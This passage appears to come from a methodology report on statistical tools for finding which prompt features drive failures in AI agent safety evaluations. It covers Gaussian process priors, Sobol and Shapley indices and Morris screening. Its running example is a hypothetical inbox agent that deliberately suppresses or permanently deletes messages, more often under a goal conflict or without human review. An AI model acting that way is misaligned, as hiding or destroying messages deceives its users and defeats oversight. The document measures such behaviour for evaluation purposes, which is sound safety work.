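Pass/fail labels can still combine different kinds of failure. The inbox agent might suppress a message deliberately or lose track of it. If a deadline increased deliberate suppression by 3 points and reduced forgetting by 3 points, it would appear to have no effect on failures. To detect these effects, the judge would have to record the type of failure and the analyst would have to fit a separate model for each type, though each model would have fewer failures to learn from. Fitting a mixture model to the same pass/fail labels would not solve the problem.

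### Noise that depends on the failure rate

Ordinary Gaussian process regression assumes constant noise variance, which is a poor fit for pass/fail results. Their variance is p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate, so it is about 25 times larger at a failure rate of 50% (0.25) than at 1% (0.0099).

Suppose half the scenarios in an evaluation fail about 50% of the time and half about 1%, and the testers run each scenario 100 times. A model with constant noise will settle on a variance of roughly 0.13 per run, the average of the two. This gives the wrong standard error for the difference between any two scenarios:

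| Failure rates of the two scenarios | Correct standard error | With constant noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 7.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 1% and 5% | 2.4 points | 5.1 points |

Where failures are common, the model underestimates the noise and fits some of it as if it were real differences. If two scenarios both fail 50% of the time, their measured failure rates will differ by at least 10 points in about 16% of comparisons, but the model predicts only 5%. If an irrelevant feature happens to differ between such scenarios, fitting the model may shorten that feature's lengthscale to account for the gap.

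Assuming constant noise can make real effects look like noise where failures are rare. Suppose a safeguard reduces the failure rate from 5% to 1%, and testers compare four pairs of scenarios with and without it. With correctly calculated standard errors, the average difference is about 3.3 standard errors, which is strong evidence of an effect. Assuming constant noise reduces this to about 1.6, so the safeguard could look irrelevant. This is a serious problem for safety evaluations, where failures are often rare and testers particularly want to know what prevents them.

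The error is small when all failure rates are between 20% and 80%, because the variance is then between 0.16 and 0.25. In the inbox example, the rates range from 2% to 16% and the variances differ by a factor of about seven, which is too much to ignore. The logistic link and the separate noise variance for each scenario, both described earlier, correct this problem.

Prediction-based relevance works with these models too. Paananen and colleagues used the KL method on the yes/no data set with a link similar to the logistic one, and the improvement over ARD was about as large as in the regression tasks. For pass/fail outcomes and small changes, their measure is approximately

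|change in p| / √(p(1 − p))

A one-percentage-point change therefore counts about five times as much at a failure rate of 1% as at 50%. The percentage-point difference would weight the two changes equally, and the odds ratio would give even more weight to the change at 1%. An on/off feature can't change by a tiny amount, so the analyst should switch it on and off in each tested scenario and compare the two predicted failure rates.

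### Lengthscales that the data cannot determine

Even with the right noise model, very different lengthscales can give almost the same predictions. Zhang proved in *Inconsistent Estimation and Asymptotically Equal Interpolations in Model-Based Geostatistics* (2004) that no method can reliably estimate all the parameters of a Matérn kernel from observations within a fixed region, however dense they become. The Matérn family includes the exponential kernel σ² exp(−d/φ), where d is the distance between two input points and the range φ acts as the lengthscale. For this kernel with up to three input features, the data determine the ratio σ²/φ but not σ² and φ separately.

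Suppose one analyst describes the effect of prompt length with a variance of 1 and a range of 1,000 words, and another uses a variance of 2 and a range of 2,000 words. The ratio is the same. Their models expect these average squared differences in log odds:

| Distance between prompts | Variance 1, range 1,000 | Variance 2, range 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 0.0199 | 0.0200 |
| 100 words | 0.190 | 0.195 |
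| 2,000 words | 1.73 | 2.53 |

The models differ noticeably only for prompts whose lengths are far apart. The range from 300 to 3,000 words contains few such pairs, and testing more lengths within it mostly adds close ones. Yet the first analyst would report twice the relevance that the second would. Both would still predict similar failure rates between the tested lengths, because predictions depend more on the ratio, which the data do determine.

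This result depends on the number of inputs. *On the consistent separation of scale and variance for Gaussian random fields* (Anderes, 2009) proved that dense observations can separate the variance from the scale when there are more than four inputs. *Microergodicity implies orthogonality of Matérn fields on bounded domains in $\mathbb{R}^4$* (2026) reports that with exactly four, the information that separates them accumulates very slowly. Both results assume continuous inputs that testers can sample ever more densely.

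Even with unlimited runs, six on/off switches would give the analyst only 64 exact failure rates, one for each combination. Those rates would determine the effect of each switch exactly, but the analyst would still have to estimate six lengthscales and a variance from them, and those estimates would remain uncertain. This is a strong reason to report predicted failure rates with and without a feature and to treat its lengthscale as an intermediate step in the calculation.

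Weakly determined lengthscales like these are one reason restarts can disagree even when they reach nearly the same marginal likelihood. Cai says the ranking is often more stable than the lengthscales, and advises against reading much into small differences.

#### A guarantee for a different method

Jiang and Tokdar (2019), in *Variable Selection Consistency of Gaussian Process Regression*, proved that a Gaussian process can identify the right set of inputs as the data grow. Their model gives each input an indicator that is 1 if the function depends on it and 0 if not. Under their assumptions, the total probability that the model assigns to all wrong sets of inputs shrinks to zero, even if the number of candidate inputs grows much faster than the number of observations.

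The proof deals with two kinds of mistake. A model that leaves out a relevant input can't get close to the true function, so the data eventually rule it out. A model with an unnecessary input can still represent the true function, but its error shrinks more slowly because it allows more possible functions. For example, the best achievable error for equally smooth functions might shrink in proportion to n^(−2/7) with three inputs and n^(−1/4) with four. With enough data, this gap makes the larger model improbable. The proof requires the true function to have limited smoothness, because the gap is too small if the function is infinitely smooth.

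This doesn't contradict Zhang's result, because one can know which inputs matter without knowing their lengthscales. But it doesn't apply to ordinary ARD, which has no indicators and picks one set of lengthscales instead of averaging over possible sets of inputs. In Jiang and Tokdar's model, all the selected inputs share a single scale, so no input has its own lengthscale to use as a measure of relevance. The theorem also assumes independent, normally distributed inputs and normal noise of known, constant variance. An evaluation with on/off features and pass/fail results violates both assumptions. Cai knows of no general proof that thresholding ARD's lengthscales finds the right inputs, and considers this an open problem.

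### Weak drivers among many features

Cai simulated 150 observations with three relevant inputs of decreasing strength, then refitted the model as more inert inputs were added. Even with 40 inputs in total, the two strongest stayed well above the inert group. The weakest fell steadily, and at 40 inputs it was barely above the inert ones. The results show one fit at each number of inputs, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how often it occurs. Pass/fail results carry less information than numerical ones, so an evaluation with 150 pass/fail runs would probably rank the inputs less reliably.

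Inert inputs distort the ranking partly because each one added is another chance for an input to match the results by luck. Distances also become less informative. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, two random scenarios with six switches differ on three of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. With 40 switches, they differ on 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The spread is much smaller relative to the average, so almost every pair of scenarios is about equally dissimilar, and the model has few close pairs from which to estimate the effect of a single switch.

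Fitting many lengthscales can also cause *overfitting*, where the marginal likelihood improves but predictions for new scenarios get worse. Checking predictions on held-out runs will reveal this. *Fast and Scalable Spike and Slab Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Gaussian Processes* (2022) warns that thresholding ARD's relevances can be unreliable with many inputs. Simulations by Hu and Dey showed that a suitable prior can make a large difference.

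#### Shrinkage priors

The *sparse axis-aligned subspace* (SAAS) prior assumes that most features have little effect but allows a few to have large ones. It works with the inverse squared lengthscale, ρ = 1/ℓ²:

τ ~ half-Cauchy(α)

ρ_d ~ half-Cauchy(τ), for each feature d

The half-Cauchy distribution covers only positive numbers and has a long tail, with half of its probability below its scale, τ. If τ is 0.01, half the features should have ρ below 0.01, which means a lengthscale above 10 and almost no effect. About 6% should have ρ above 0.1, which means a lengthscale below 3.2, and 0.6% should have a lengthscale below 1. Under this prior, two or three of 40 features should therefore have a lengthscale below 3.2. The data determine which ones and also adjust τ, so the analyst does not have to specify the number of drivers in advance.

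Cai reports that SAAS's inventors found it needs sampling rather than maximisation to work well with many inputs. The software draws hundreds or thousands of sets of lengthscales, as in Neal's version of ARD, and the resulting ranges show whether two features clearly differ in relevance or could swap places in the ranking. However, no relevance is exactly zero, so the analyst still needs an inert input or another threshold. Each draw also requires factorising the covariance matrix at least once.

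#### Inclusion probabilities

Linkletter and colleagues used their inert input with a spike-and-slab prior, which sets ρ to exactly zero with probability 1 − π and otherwise draws it from a continuous distribution. This gives a *posterior inclusion probability*, the probability that the feature has any effect, given the data and the model.

The inclusion probability depends on π. Suppose the results are 18 times as probable with a deadline effect as without one. The inclusion probability is then 67% if π is 0.1 and 95% if π is 0.5. A common rule selects features with an inclusion probability above 50%, so it would select the deadline in both cases, but a report should still state π and show how the inclusion probability changes with it.

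An inclusion probability helps decide whether to list a feature as a driver. It doesn't measure importance, because a feature with a tiny effect can have a probability near 100% if there are enough runs. Calculating it exactly means considering every subset of features. There are 128 subsets in the inbox evaluation but about a trillion with 40 features. Older methods sampled the subsets, which took a lot of computation. *Fast and Scalable Spike and Slab Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Gaussian Processes* uses an approximation that Cai considers the most practical option for large data sets.

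#### Combining the remedies

Both priors reduce false relevance when there are many features, but ranking features by lengthscale still favours curved effects under either prior. A prediction-based measure corrects much of that bias, but it depends on the fitted model and will reproduce any overfitting. It therefore makes sense to fit the model with a prior and then rank features by their effect on its predictions. Paananen and colleagues did this on their real data sets, using a prior that discouraged very short lengthscales.

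For the seven features in the inbox evaluation, it should be enough to fit a latent function with a weak prior and several restarts, then compare the predicted failure rates with each feature switched on and off. SAAS or spike-and-slab priors are worth the extra computation when there are several dozen features, or when evaluators have to report how certain they are that a feature matters.

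## Dividing the variation in failures among features

Lengthscales and prediction-based scores can rank features, but a score of 0.4 means little by itself. A *Sobol index* is easier to interpret because it is a share of the variation in the failure rate across scenarios. Analysts can calculate Sobol indices for any function of the features, smooth or not, including the predictions of a logistic regression or a Gaussian process.

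### First-order and total indices

Suppose the testers set the features independently, and let p(X) be the failure rate of a randomly drawn scenario. Each feature i has two main indices:

first-order index = Var(E[p(X) | X_i]) / Var(p(X))

total index = E[Var(p(X) | X_~i)] / Var(p(X))

E is an average, Var is a variance, and X_~i stands for every feature except i. The analyst computes the first-order index by averaging the failure rate at each value of feature i and taking the variance of those averages. For the total index, the analyst holds the other features fixed, measures how much the failure rate varies as feature i changes, and averages this over the settings of the other features. The total index therefore includes every interaction that involves feature i, which the first-order index leaves out.

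In the inbox example, the failure rate is 16% with a goal conflict and no human review, 4% with a conflict and review, and 2% in the other two cases. The variance of these four rates is 34 squared percentage points. The average rates with and without a conflict are 10% and 2%, which have a variance of 16, so the conflict's first-order index is 16/34, or 0.47. Without review, the conflict raises the rate from 2% to 16%, a variance of 49. With review, it raises the rate from 2% to 4%, a variance of 1. These two variances average 25, so the conflict's total index is 25/34, or 0.74. Human review has a first-order index of 0.26 and a total index of 0.53. About a quarter of the variance comes from the interaction between the two features, and both total indices include it, so they add up to more than 1.

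### Failures that need several features at once

The gap between the two indices can be much larger. Suppose an agent fails exactly when k particular features are all on, and each feature is on in half the scenarios, independently of the others.

The agent fails in 2^−k of scenarios, so the variance is 2^−k(1 − 2^−k). When feature i is off, the failure rate is 0, and when it is on, the rate is 2^−(k−1). The variance of two equally likely values is a quarter of their squared difference, which here is 2^−2k. Therefore

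first-order index = 2^−2k / [2^−k(1 − 2^−k)] = 1 / (2^k − 1)

For the total index, feature i makes a difference only if the other k − 1 features are all on. This has probability 2^−(k−1), and the outcome then has a variance of 1/4. Therefore

total index = 2^−(k+1) / [2^−k(1 − 2^−k)] = 2^(k−1) / (2^k − 1)

| Features needed | Failure rate | First-order index of each | Total index of each |
|---|---|---|---|
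| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Five features form 31 possible groups of one or more features, and the variance divides equally among these groups. Each feature on its own accounts for 1/31 of the variance, but it belongs to 16 of the groups.

Switching off any one of the five features would prevent every failure, yet each has a first-order index of only 0.03. A low first-order index means that the feature by itself predicts poorly which scenarios will fail. The feature can still be important, and its main effect can still be easy to detect. Here, 1,000 random runs should produce about 31 failures, all with all five features on. Before dropping a feature, an analyst should check that its total index is close to zero.

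Both indices also depend on how often each feature appears. If each of the five features appeared in 90% of scenarios, the first-order index would rise to 0.16 and the total index would fall to 0.24, although the agent would behave exactly as before.

### A million simulated burns

In *Nondimensionalization, Variational Inequalities and Uncertainty Quantification in a Morphoelastic Model*, Den Hertog and Vermolen (2026) found a similar pattern in real pass/fail results from simulations of how skin heals after a burn. The program that solves their equations sometimes breaks down. To find out which parameters were responsible, they ran 983,040 simulations, varying 29 parameters between 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, and recorded whether each simulation finished.

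The largest total indices were 0.56 for the density of collagen in healthy skin, 0.44 for the rate at which cells secrete signalling molecules, and 0.42 for the rate at which those molecules break down. The first-order indices were all much lower. Den Hertog and Vermolen found no significant interactions between pairs of parameters, and took this to mean that the important interactions involve three or more.

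That is plausible, but pairs could still matter together. In the five-feature example, each pair accounts for only 3% of the variance, while the ten pairs together account for 32%. The simulator has 406 pairs of parameters, so many small interactions could add up even if none is significant on its own.

Den Hertog and Vermolen also conclude that changing individual parameters can't reliably prevent breakdowns. Low first-order indices don't establish this, since removing one of the five features in the earlier example would prevent every failure. Their data suggest that changing one parameter could help. An existing stability condition combines the three leading parameters with a fourth, and the program failed in 49% of the simulations that violated the condition, compared with 9% of those that met it. A high enough collagen density satisfies the condition whatever the other three values are.

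A parameter's rank also depended on how it was defined. The initial density of collagen in the wound ranked 27th out of 29. In a separate analysis, which ranked rescaled parameters by their correlation with failure, the ratio of this density to the density in healthy skin came fourth, partly because the density in healthy skin was the most influential parameter. Evaluators could run into the same problem if they replaced the length of a prompt with the share of it that describes a goal conflict.

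### Estimating the indices

The standard method compares pairs of runs that share some of their features. For the inbox agent, the testers would:

1. Draw two separate tables of N random scenarios, A and B.
2. For each feature, make a copy of A and replace that feature's column with the column from B.
3. Run every scenario in A, B and the copies.

A scenario in A and its copy differ only in the chosen feature. Half the average squared difference between their outcomes estimates the numerator of the total index. The copy and the matching scenario in B have the same value for the chosen feature, but their other features come from separate draws. The covariance of their outcomes estimates the numerator of the first-order index.

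With d features, this takes N(d + 2) runs, or 9,000 for the seven inbox features if N is 1,000. Den Hertog and Vermolen used a version that also estimates pairwise interactions and takes N(2d + 2) runs, with N set to 16,384.

Missing results are a bigger problem here than in an ordinary random sample. In a second analysis by Den Hertog and Vermolen, 1.47% of nearly four million simulations failed to finish. The simulations came in blocks of 60, so discarding every incomplete block would have lost about 59% of the data. They replaced the missing results with the median instead. Evaluators whose runs sometimes time out would also have to choose between discarding incomplete blocks and filling in the missing results.

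Fitting a surrogate to ordinary random runs and calculating the indices from its predictions often takes less computation, but the indices will reproduce any mistakes in the surrogate.

#### Morris screening

*Morris screening*, which the statistician Max Morris published in 1991, uses fewer evaluations to identify features worth studying further. The analyst starts from a random scenario and changes one feature at a time, keeping each change in place while making the next, until every feature has changed once. This takes d + 1 evaluations for d features. The analyst repeats the process from perhaps 5 to 15 random starting points to measure each feature's effect under different values of the other features.

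The average absolute effect measures how much a feature matters, and the standard deviation shows whether its effect depends on the other features or on the feature's own value. In the inbox example, the goal conflict adds either 14 or 2 points, which gives an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 6. A deadline that adds 3 points under review and subtracts 3 points without review has an average effect of zero but an average absolute effect of 3.

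Morris screening with ten starting points and seven features requires only 80 evaluations. However, each evaluation has to estimate a failure rate, and a single pass or fail is a very poor estimate. With 100 runs per evaluation, the total is 8,000 runs. Even then, if the agent failed 6% of the time, a feature with no effect would have an average absolute effect of about 2.7 percentage points, because random errors don't cancel once the analyst takes absolute values. Morris screening is therefore best suited to systems that give a repeatable, numerical output. For a pass/fail agent, drawing every feature's value at random and fitting a regression usually makes better use of the runs.

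### Separating chance from effect

The burn simulator gives the same result whenever its parameters are the same, so all the variation in its results comes from the parameters. A language model agent adds variation of its own. The *law of total variance* separates the two. If Y is 1 when a run fails and 0 when it passes, then

Var(Y) = Var(p(X)) + E[p(X)(1 − p(X))]

The first term is the between-prompt variance, and the second, which is due to chance, is the within-prompt variance.

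Suppose, for simplicity, that only the goal conflict affects the inbox agent, which fails 10% of the time with a conflict and 2% without one. Half the scenarios have a conflict, so the two terms are

Var(p(X)) = (0.10 − 0.02)² / 4 = 0.0016

E[p(X)(1 − p(X))] = (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 2 = 0.0548

The total variance of single runs is 0.0564. The goal conflict explains all the variance in the failure rate, but only 0.0016/0.0564, or about 2.8%, of the variance of single runs. The 2.8% is low because even the worst scenarios fail only 10% of the time, so nobody can predict which runs will fail. The conflict still matters, since removing it would cut the failure rate in those scenarios by four fifths. An analyst who reports a Sobol index should say which variance it refers to.

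Chance variation also distorts the standard estimate of the total index. Two runs of the same scenario sometimes give different results, and the estimate includes that difference in the effect of whichever feature the testers changed. In this example, a feature with no effect on the results, such as an unused coin toss, would get a total index of about 0.97. To correct for this, the testers can run the scenarios in A a second time without changing anything, calculate half the average squared difference between the two sets of results, and subtract it from the numerator of each total index. They don't need to correct the numerator of the first-order index, because the chance errors in the two runs are independent.

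#### Too few repeats

Averaging several runs of each scenario reduces the chance variation but doesn't remove it. With r runs per scenario, the variance of the measured failure rates is

Var(p(X)) + E[p(X)(1 − p(X))] / r

The true failure rates in the example have a standard deviation of 4 points. The measured rates vary more:

| Runs of each scenario | Standard deviation of measured rates | Share of their variance due to real differences |
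|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.7 points | 2.8% |
| 5 | 11.2 points | 13% |
| 20 | 6.6 points | 37% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 74% |

An analyst who ran each scenario five times and treated the averages as true failure rates would overestimate the variance between scenarios almost eightfold, making the agent seem far more sensitive to its prompts than it is.

To correct for this, the analyst can subtract an estimate of the remaining chance variation:

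estimated Var(p(X)) = variance of measured rates − average of [m(1 − m) / (r − 1)]

where m is the measured rate for a scenario. With five runs each, the expected values are 0.01256 − 0.01096, which gives the correct 0.0016. The formula requires at least two runs per scenario. With exactly two, it amounts to taking the covariance between first and second runs. The estimate can be negative when the real differences are small, which means that the data can't distinguish them from zero.

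### Wording and item difficulty

Scenarios with identical features can still differ in their wording, so it is useful to split the variance into three parts. If testers write several versions of each test item and run each version several times, then

total variance = variance between items + average variance between versions of an item + average variance between runs of a version

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to six multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. The models answered the original questions and 15 kinds of altered version, including paraphrases written by GPT-4o and versions with typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt or an added persona. The alterations were supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged. A judge model checked 2,400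 examples of the four riskiest kinds and found only five that had lost information needed to answer the question.

The alterations accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness for most of the open-weight models and more than about 25% for the two commercial models. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance came from the alterations, while on the other four benchmarks, most of it came from differences in question difficulty.

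Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and assumed that repeated runs would give nearly the same answer. This is reasonable for the open-weight models, because the team scored them by the probabilities they assigned to the answer options, which involves no random choice of words. The commercial models wrote out their answers, and any randomness in those answers counts as an effect of the alterations. The team therefore describes its estimate as an upper bound.

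Average accuracy changed much less than one might expect from these shares. Across all the alterations, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 77.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 74.0% to 70.0% for GPT-5. The average can stay almost constant while individual answers change, because some questions go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Suppose a model always answers a quarter of the questions correctly, always gets another quarter wrong, and answers the rest correctly in half of their versions. Its accuracy could be 50% for every kind of alteration, yet the alterations would account for half of the variance.

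The share depends on which alterations the researchers chose and how severe they were. The default setting for typos gave each word a 50% chance of being changed, far more than most users would produce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* attributed about 80% of the variance on MMLU to differences between questions, whereas in *Brittlebench* the alterations accounted for most of it. These shares are specific to a model and a set of prompts, so evaluators can't assume they will hold in a safety evaluation. The inbox testers could estimate their own by writing several versions of each scenario and running each version at least twice.

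### Rare failures

Sobol indices take many runs to estimate when failures are rare, because in most pairs both runs pass, which gives almost no information about the features. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for estimating the failure probability alone. If that probability is about 10^−r, ordinary sampling takes 10^(r+2) runs to estimate it with an error of 10%. Estimating a failure rate of 0.1% would therefore take 100,000 runs.

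Estimating the indices takes more runs. Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of scenarios, always gives the same result for the same scenario, and has a feature with a total index of 0.5. In pairs of scenarios that differ only in that feature, the outcome would differ in about one pair out of 1,000. The testers would need 100,000 pairs to observe about 100 with different outcomes, which would give an error of about 10%. With seven features, the standard method would take 900,000 runs.

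Analysts can avoid much of this cost by reusing failures that they have already collected. By Bayes' rule, a feature value that is twice as common among failures as among all scenarios must double the failure rate. The first-order index for single runs is therefore

[p / (1 − p)] × Var(frequency among failures / frequency among all scenarios)

where p is the overall failure rate and the variance is taken over all scenarios. In the inbox example, the goal conflict appears in half of the scenarios but in five sixths of the failures. The ratio is 1.67 with a conflict and 0.33 without one, which gives a variance of 0.44. Multiplying by 0.06/0.94 gives 0.028, the same 2.8% as before.

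The testers chose how often each feature appears in the scenarios, so they need only the overall failure rate and a sample of failures. The same formula works for any group of features, so the testers can estimate every index from a single set of failures without running the agent again. If the failures came from a search, they have to apply importance weights first.

The analyst still has to find the failures before reusing them. In a test with 30 inputs, Monteiro and colleagues' estimates stabilized after about 5,000 or 6,000 failures. At the test's failure rate of about 0.1%, collecting 5,000 by ordinary sampling would take about five million runs, so the method works best alongside importance sampling or another efficient search. An evaluation with a few on/off features would probably need fewer failures, because the analyst could count how often each combination occurs instead of estimating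 a continuous distribution in many dimensions.

### What causes failures and what makes them worse

The indices so far concern whether a failure occurs. An analyst might instead want to know what distinguishes the worst failures from the milder ones. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) calls the first task *target sensitivity analysis* and the second *conditional sensitivity analysis*. The first uses all the scenarios, while the second uses only the failures and studies how the outcome varies among them.

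Target and conditional analyses can rank features very differently. Suppose the inbox agent suppresses messages only when there is a goal conflict, usually by postponing them, but by deleting them permanently if its instructions tell it to act independently. The goal conflict would be important in a target analysis but would have no importance in a conditional one, because it would be present in every failure. The instruction to act independently would be important only in the conditional analysis. A company should look at the target analysis if it wants to prevent suppression and the conditional analysis if it wants to limit the damage.

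A conditional analysis needs a judge that scores severity, because every failure is otherwise recorded as 1. It also loses one of the main benefits of a designed experiment, since features that the testers set independently can still be correlated among the failures. With the four inbox failure rates of 2%, 16%, 2% and 4%, a goal conflict is present in 89% of the failures without human review and in 67% of those with it.

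### Correlated features

Sobol indices are hard to interpret when features are correlated, because several features may account for the same variation. In the careless version of the inbox evaluation, where 80% of the long prompts and 20% of the short ones contain a goal conflict, long prompts fail 8.4% of the time and short ones 3.6%, although only the conflict affects failures. As shares of the variance in the failure rate, the indices are:

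| | Goal conflict | Prompt length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| Total index | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Shapley effect | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The first-order indices count the overlap between the two features twice, and the total indices leave it out. The total index of the goal conflict is smaller than its first-order index, which can't happen with independent features.

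*Shapley effects* divide the overlap between the features. They use a rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members, the same rule behind the Shapley values that can divide credit among the words of a single prompt. The analyst adds the features one at a time, records how much each increases the share of variance explained, and averages these increases over every possible order. If the goal conflict comes first, it explains all the variance and length adds nothing. If length comes first, it explains 0.36 of the variance and the conflict adds the other 0.64. The averages are 0.82 for the conflict and 0.18 for length.

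Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 1, which makes them easy to report. When features are independent, the variance from each interaction is divided equally among the features involved. In the example where failure requires five features, each feature has a Shapley effect of 0.2, which may be a more useful summary than a first-order index of 0.03 or a total index of 0.52.

However, prompt length gets 18% of the credit in the table, although changing it would have no effect on failures. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley effects can credit an input that has no influence on the output, and that they can't separate interactions from correlations. Setting the features independently of one another avoids both problems.

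#### Many correlated features

Il Idrissi and colleagues introduced *target Shapley effects*, which apply this rule to whether a failure occurs. These effects are hard to compute with many features because the number of groups of features doubles with each new feature. Thirty features form about a billion groups, each needing its own index. Monteiro and colleagues say that existing methods typically handle fewer than ten inputs.

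They solve this with two shortcuts. First, they average over a random sample of orders instead of all orders, so 100 orders of 30 features require at most 2,900 group indices. Second, they calculate each index from the same set of failures, using the formula that compares how common feature values are among failures and among all scenarios. For a group of continuous features, this requires estimating a probability distribution in many dimensions. They use half of the failures to estimate the distribution and the other half to calculate the index, then repeat with different splits to see how much the index changes.

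In the test with 30 inputs, the output was a weighted sum of correlated, normally distributed inputs, so the team could calculate the correct indices for comparison. The team used 5,000 failures and tried three ways of estimating the distribution. A mixture of five normal distributions gave the most precise estimates overall and took about an hour and a half on a desktop computer. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bump around each data point, was slightly faster, but its estimates were much less certain. Normalizing flows, which are neural networks that learn distributions, took 26 hours and had trouble estimating the largest effects.

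The results were less accurate on a ten-input model of forest fire spread. All three methods gave similar answers, but these did not match reference values from many more simulations. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that the methods may have made the same mistake because the distribution was too complex, or that the sample of orders was unsuitable. Their error bounds, which measure how much the estimates vary, would not reveal a shared mistake because they don't include bias in the estimated distribution.

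Evaluators of language models would also have to first estimate, using repeated runs, how much of the variance the features explain, and then divide only that part. The unmodified procedure assumes that the features together explain 100% of the variance, which is true for a simulator that always gives the same result for the same inputs. In the simplified inbox example, the features explain only 2.8% of the variance of single runs. The unmodified procedure would divide the other 97% equally among the features, so with seven features each would get about 14% of the variance from chance alone.

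## Gaussian processes on discrete prompts

A Gaussian process predicts the failure rate of an untested input from the results of nearby inputs, so it needs a measure of distance between inputs. For prompt length, the difference in word count works. The distance is less obvious between two scenarios when only one has a deadline, or between two pages of text.

### Yes/no features

If the testers code a switch as 0 or 1, two scenarios with different settings are exactly 1 apart on that feature. The ARD kernel then multiplies their covariance by

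ρ = exp(−1 / 2ℓ²)

Here ρ is the correlation that the model expects, before any runs, between the log odds of failure with and without the feature when everything else is the same. The lengthscale ℓ is just an indirect way of writing ρ. If the variance σ_f² is 1, three lengthscales imply the following:

| Lengthscale | Correlation ρ | Typical odds ratio for the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.7 (or 1/3.7) |
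| 1 | 0.61 | 2.4 (or 1/2.4) |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.2 (or 1/1.2) |

The last column converts one standard deviation of the difference in log odds, √(2(1 − ρ)), into an odds ratio.

A switch has no values between 0 and 1, so neither smoothness nor the bias towards curved effects matters here. But the correlation at a given lengthscale still depends on the kernel. With the Matérn-5/2 formula that Cai gives, a lengthscale of 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52 instead of 0.61, so lengthscales from different kernels are not comparable.

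ρ is different from the correlation in a scatterplot of results. Suppose the rule against hiding messages lowered the log odds by 2 in every inbox scenario. Plotting the log odds with the rule against those without it would give a straight line, with a correlation of 1. But if σ_f² is 1, a ρ of 0.98 makes a gap of 2 extremely unlikely, so the fitted ρ would have to be much lower.

The lengthscales also determine how much the model expects switches to interact. An effect that involves a particular set of switches gets a weight of (1 − ρ)/2 for each switch in the set and (1 + ρ)/2 for each switch outside it, all multiplied together. If the six inbox switches have the same lengthscale and each is on in half the scenarios, the expected variance in log odds divides up like this:

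| Lengthscale of all six | Main effects | Interactions of two | Interactions of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| 1 | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

This can make the lengthscales misleading. If all six switches had strong effects that didn't interact, the best fit would combine long lengthscales with a large σ_f². An analyst who looked only at the lengthscales might conclude that none of the switches mattered. Comparing the predicted failure rates with each switch on and off would reveal the mistake.

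### Categories with several values

The inbox testers might also vary who sent the critical message: a colleague, a manager, an auditor or a journalist. Numbering the senders from 1 to 4 would arbitrarily put a colleague three times as far from a journalist as from a manager. Numbers make sense only for values with a natural order, such as dates.

A common alternative gives each sender its own 0/1 column and its own lengthscale. Two different senders, a and b, then differ in two columns, so their correlation is

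exp(−1 / 2ℓ_a² − 1 / 2ℓ_b²)

If the journalist has a lengthscale of 0.5 and the others have lengthscales of 3, the correlation is 0.13 between the journalist and anyone else, and 0.89 between any two of the others. Giving each value its own lengthscale works well when one value is unlike the rest.

It can't represent two separate groups of values, though. Suppose the agent treats colleagues and managers alike, and auditors and journalists alike, but treats the two pairs very differently. A high correlation within each pair requires long lengthscales for all four senders, which makes the correlations between the pairs high too. The analyst could estimate a separate correlation for every pair of values, but that requires six correlations for four senders and 28 for the eight dates in the propensity study. Here it is better to add a yes/no feature for whether the sender works at the company.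 This feature needs only one lengthscale, and the testers can change the feature directly.

With few runs, it may be safest to use the same correlation for every pair of different values. This treats all the senders as equally dissimilar, but it leaves only one number to estimate.

### Distances between long strings

Distances between prompts are less informative with 40 switches than with six. The problem is much worse if an analyst avoids choosing features by coding the whole text, for example with one column for each word in a vocabulary, set to 1 if the word appears.

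Two random strings of 10 bits (0s and 1s) differ in 5 places on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Two random strings of 1,000 bits differ in 500 places on average, with a standard deviation of 16. Suppose all the bits share one lengthscale, chosen so that a pair at the average distance has a correlation of 0.5. Pairs within one standard deviation of that distance then have correlations between 0.40 and 0.62 for 10 bits, but between 0.49 and 0.51 for 1,000 bits. With 1,000 bits, the Gaussian process therefore gives almost equal weight to every tested string, so its prediction for a new string is close to the overall average.

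With the same lengthscale, two 1,000-bit strings that differ in one bit have a correlation of 0.999. This builds in the assumption that no single word matters much. A separate lengthscale for each bit would relax that assumption, but the analyst would have to estimate 1,000 of them, perhaps from a few dozen failures.

Distances between versions of one inbox scenario are more informative than these calculations for random strings suggest, because the versions share most of their words. Distances are less informative when the prompts come from many unrelated scenarios.

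### Embeddings

The usual way to apply a Gaussian process to prompts is to use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts lie close together. Two prompts that make the same request in different words can then be neighbours. The Gaussian process can treat these numbers, typically hundreds or thousands per prompt, as ordinary continuous inputs.

Using embeddings makes the lengthscales very hard to interpret. If the 212th number in the embedding has a short lengthscale, the testers learn that something about the text predicts failure, but they can't edit that number directly. The individual numbers may not even correspond to distinct properties. Rotating all the embeddings together changes their coordinates but not the distances between them. If failures depended on a single direction in the embedding space, ARD could identify one relevant coordinate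 before the rotation and two equally relevant ones after it.

Embeddings can also barely change when a small edit matters. Deleting "not" from the rule against hiding messages reverses its meaning, but removes only one word from a prompt that may have thousands. Suppose this moves the embedding by 0.1, while unrelated prompts are about 1 apart and the lengthscale is 0.5. The two versions would have a correlation of 0.98, so the Gaussian process would predict nearly the same failure rate for both.

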